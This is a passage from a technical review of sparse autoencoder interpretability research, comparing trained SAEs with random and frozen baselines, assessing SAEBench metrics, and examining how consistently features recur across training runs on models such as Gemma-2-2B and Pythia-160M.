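Explained variance measures reconstruction. For the probing score, evaluators pick the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as someone's profession or the language of a text, and measure its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. Evaluators might replace feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

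These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieves all three scores, because the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

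The editing scores are also easy to misread. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, the editing score hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, while a frozen SAE that had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, scored 0.485.

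The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it is a weaker null than a fully random decoder. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. An atom that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, almost 30 times the typical cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is also trained, so a feature could respond to exactly the right inputs even though its atom still points mostly in a random direction.

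Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. A soft-frozen SAE therefore can't recover most features by the usual strict standard, though it may still have learned something about them.

Their ablation suggests that letting atoms move even slightly makes a large difference. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits movement to at most 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681. With atoms fixed at directions drawn in the same way, the figures were 0.430 and 0.562.

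Probing depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that, so a good probing score with frozen atoms shows only that the test is insensitive to the atoms. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing. It scored 0.638, and its lead over guessing was well over half that of the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

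Interpretability was measured by how well a feature's description predicts its activity. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. Interpretability scores therefore depend on learning, but very little on whether the atoms point in the right directions, which is what recovery means.

### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Features from the trained version were easier to describe in the smaller models, but the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the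 largest.

A harsher control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Interpretability scores fell almost to chance under this control, so the test can separate some kinds of noise from real structure.

The features from the random models may be real features of the text. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the dictionary but not the sparse code, just as with word vectors. A random network can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in its input. Even in a random model, each token has its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" or for "Monday", and a language model can easily describe it. A high score shows that a feature corresponds to something in the text, but the model the SAE was trained on needn't have learned anything about it.

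Heap and colleagues found that one simple measure, how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as features came to depend more on meaning and less on individual words. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

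The team also trained SAEs on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, then compared how sparse the codes were at each level of explained variance. GloVe's advantage over the Gaussian vectors was smaller than that of artificial data built from sparse features. Passing the GloVe vectors through a small random network improved the trade-off between sparsity and explained variance, although such a network can't add any information about language.

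This comparison was run only once, and real vectors contain noise that the artificial data lacked. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons of word vectors with a null with no atoms, and it only modestly supports the idea that GloVe vectors are sparse sums.

### Checking the benchmarks themselves

If several scores are similar for trained SAEs and partly random ones, the scores may be flawed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

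Two of the measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the evaluators switch off the features related to gender. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class. When the evaluators switched off 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, as though training made the SAE worse.

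Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the true directions as its atoms and the true codes as its output. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal at the metric's usual setting.

Sparse probing did much better, and SAEs whose atoms were closer to the true directions generally scored higher. But sparse probing stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. When the classifier could use 16 features, nearly every SAE detected individual known features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The same may happen with real activations. The four designs that Nelson and colleagues compared on Pythia-160M had probing accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909, although some were much more stable between runs than others.

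Noise makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin tested an SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, and estimated that two single-feature probing scores must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably distinguished with one evaluation of each. The frozen decoder scored only 0.029 lower than the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes smaller differences detectable, but a near tie on such a test is still weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

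Chanin couldn't check interpretability or RAVEL scores against known features, because both scores require real language and the artificial features have no meaning. The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the fully trained SAE on these two measures. We therefore don't know whether it learned nearly as much about the true features or whether the tests failed to detect what it hadn't learned.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

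Agreement between training runs is useful evidence because it requires neither known features nor human judgement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting values. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

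Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but the closest feature in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 with it. Neither a good description nor a coherent list of top words in the word intrusion test guarantees that a feature will appear again when training is repeated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be read as a complete list of what the model uses. Faruqui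 and colleagues treated sparse codes for word vectors in much the same way.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another part of Pythia-160M and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms from different TopK runs. Two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.15. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

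In their results, agreement was much higher for features that were active more often. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle and Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where the SAEs mostly found common features.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise agreement between runs, which probably raised the scores and may have changed which design scored higher.

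### How the matching rule changes the figure

The published figures range from 2% to 83%, partly because researchers count matches differently.

| Study | What counts as agreement | SAEs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | encoder and decoder choose the same partner, both with a cosine of at least 0.7 | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | average cosine of atoms after the best one-to-one matching | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | 0.80 |
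| Gerasimov and colleagues | some atom in the other run has a cosine of at least 0.7 | GPT-2, 16,384 features | 75% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | encoder and decoder choose the same partner, at any cosine | Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 features | 83% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose's rule | the same two SAEs | 29% |

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in all the others. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The figures in the table are for a sample of 50 million tokens.

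The last two rows show the effect of the rule most clearly because they describe the same pair of SAEs. Under the looser rule, a feature counts as matched if its encoder vector and its atom, matched separately, pair it with the same partner. The stricter rule also requires both to point in nearly the same direction as the partner's. With a sample of 5 million tokens, the gap was even wider, with 67% of features matched under the looser rule and 2% under the stricter one. Many features therefore had a recognisable counterpart in the reference SAE long before they pointed in the same direction as that counterpart.

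Other choices matter much less. For example, matching can require each feature to have its own partner or let several features share the nearest one. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods and got almost the same matches from each, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

An average cosine is hard to compare with a percentage. The average would be 0.80 if 80% of the features matched perfectly and the rest had nothing in common, but also if every feature matched moderately well. Song and colleagues' results are closer to the first case, since 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their average of 0.80 and Paulo and Belrose's 42% are therefore less contradictory than they look, especially since the dictionaries differed in size and came from different parts of the model.

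The threshold also affects comparisons with older work. Arora and colleagues' discourse atoms recurred fairly often under a stricter threshold than any in the table. But their dictionaries were much smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more between training runs.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that an SAE can perform well before its features are reproducible. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE, while strict agreement was still rising quickly. They prove that with enough data, SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge on the same features. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, both of which are in doubt.

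### What agreement can establish

Two runs that disagree can't both have recovered the true dictionary exactly, but having more features than the data can make runs disagree even when recovery is good. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80. The true directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their learned counterparts, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its extra features differently. SAEs for language models probably have too few features, so extra features are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between their runs.

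Some of the differences between runs may be differences in the axes chosen within a space that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the team removed four unstable features for every stable one.

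As a group, though, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were much the same in every run, so the features weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features confined to a low-dimensional space, where the SAEs found the space but not the individual features. The circle of months in word vectors has the same ambiguity. So even if an SAE has found a region for, say, word endings, it may be wrong to treat each feature in that region as a unit.

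Agreement between SAEs also counts as evidence only if it comes from the data, and a shared starting point can produce it too. Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope, and other researchers matched features between its neighbouring layers and found that they corresponded well. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, so part of that correspondence probably comes from the seed.

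This is plausible because atoms can stay near their starting values for a long time. When Korznikov and colleagues checked a JumpReLU SAE after 5% of its training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had barely changed direction.

The results of Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. In two of their three examples of matched features, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, such as 2782. The order of features is arbitrary, so if the SAEs had started from independent random values, fewer than one matched pair in 16,000 would share a number. The SAEs therefore probably started from the same random values. One of these two pairs had an alignment below 0.2, and its descriptions were only loosely related: the word "average" in one SAE and mathematical formatting in the other. The looser rule may match pairs like this because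 the SAEs started from the same values, even if they didn't learn the same feature. SAEs with different starting values might agree even less than the table suggests.

Using different random seeds removes this bias, but not one that comes from the training objective. If the sparsity penalty favours an atom that combines "dog" and "animal", as in Dorrell's analysis, every well-trained SAE would learn that atom from any starting point, so more runs would only reproduce the mistake.
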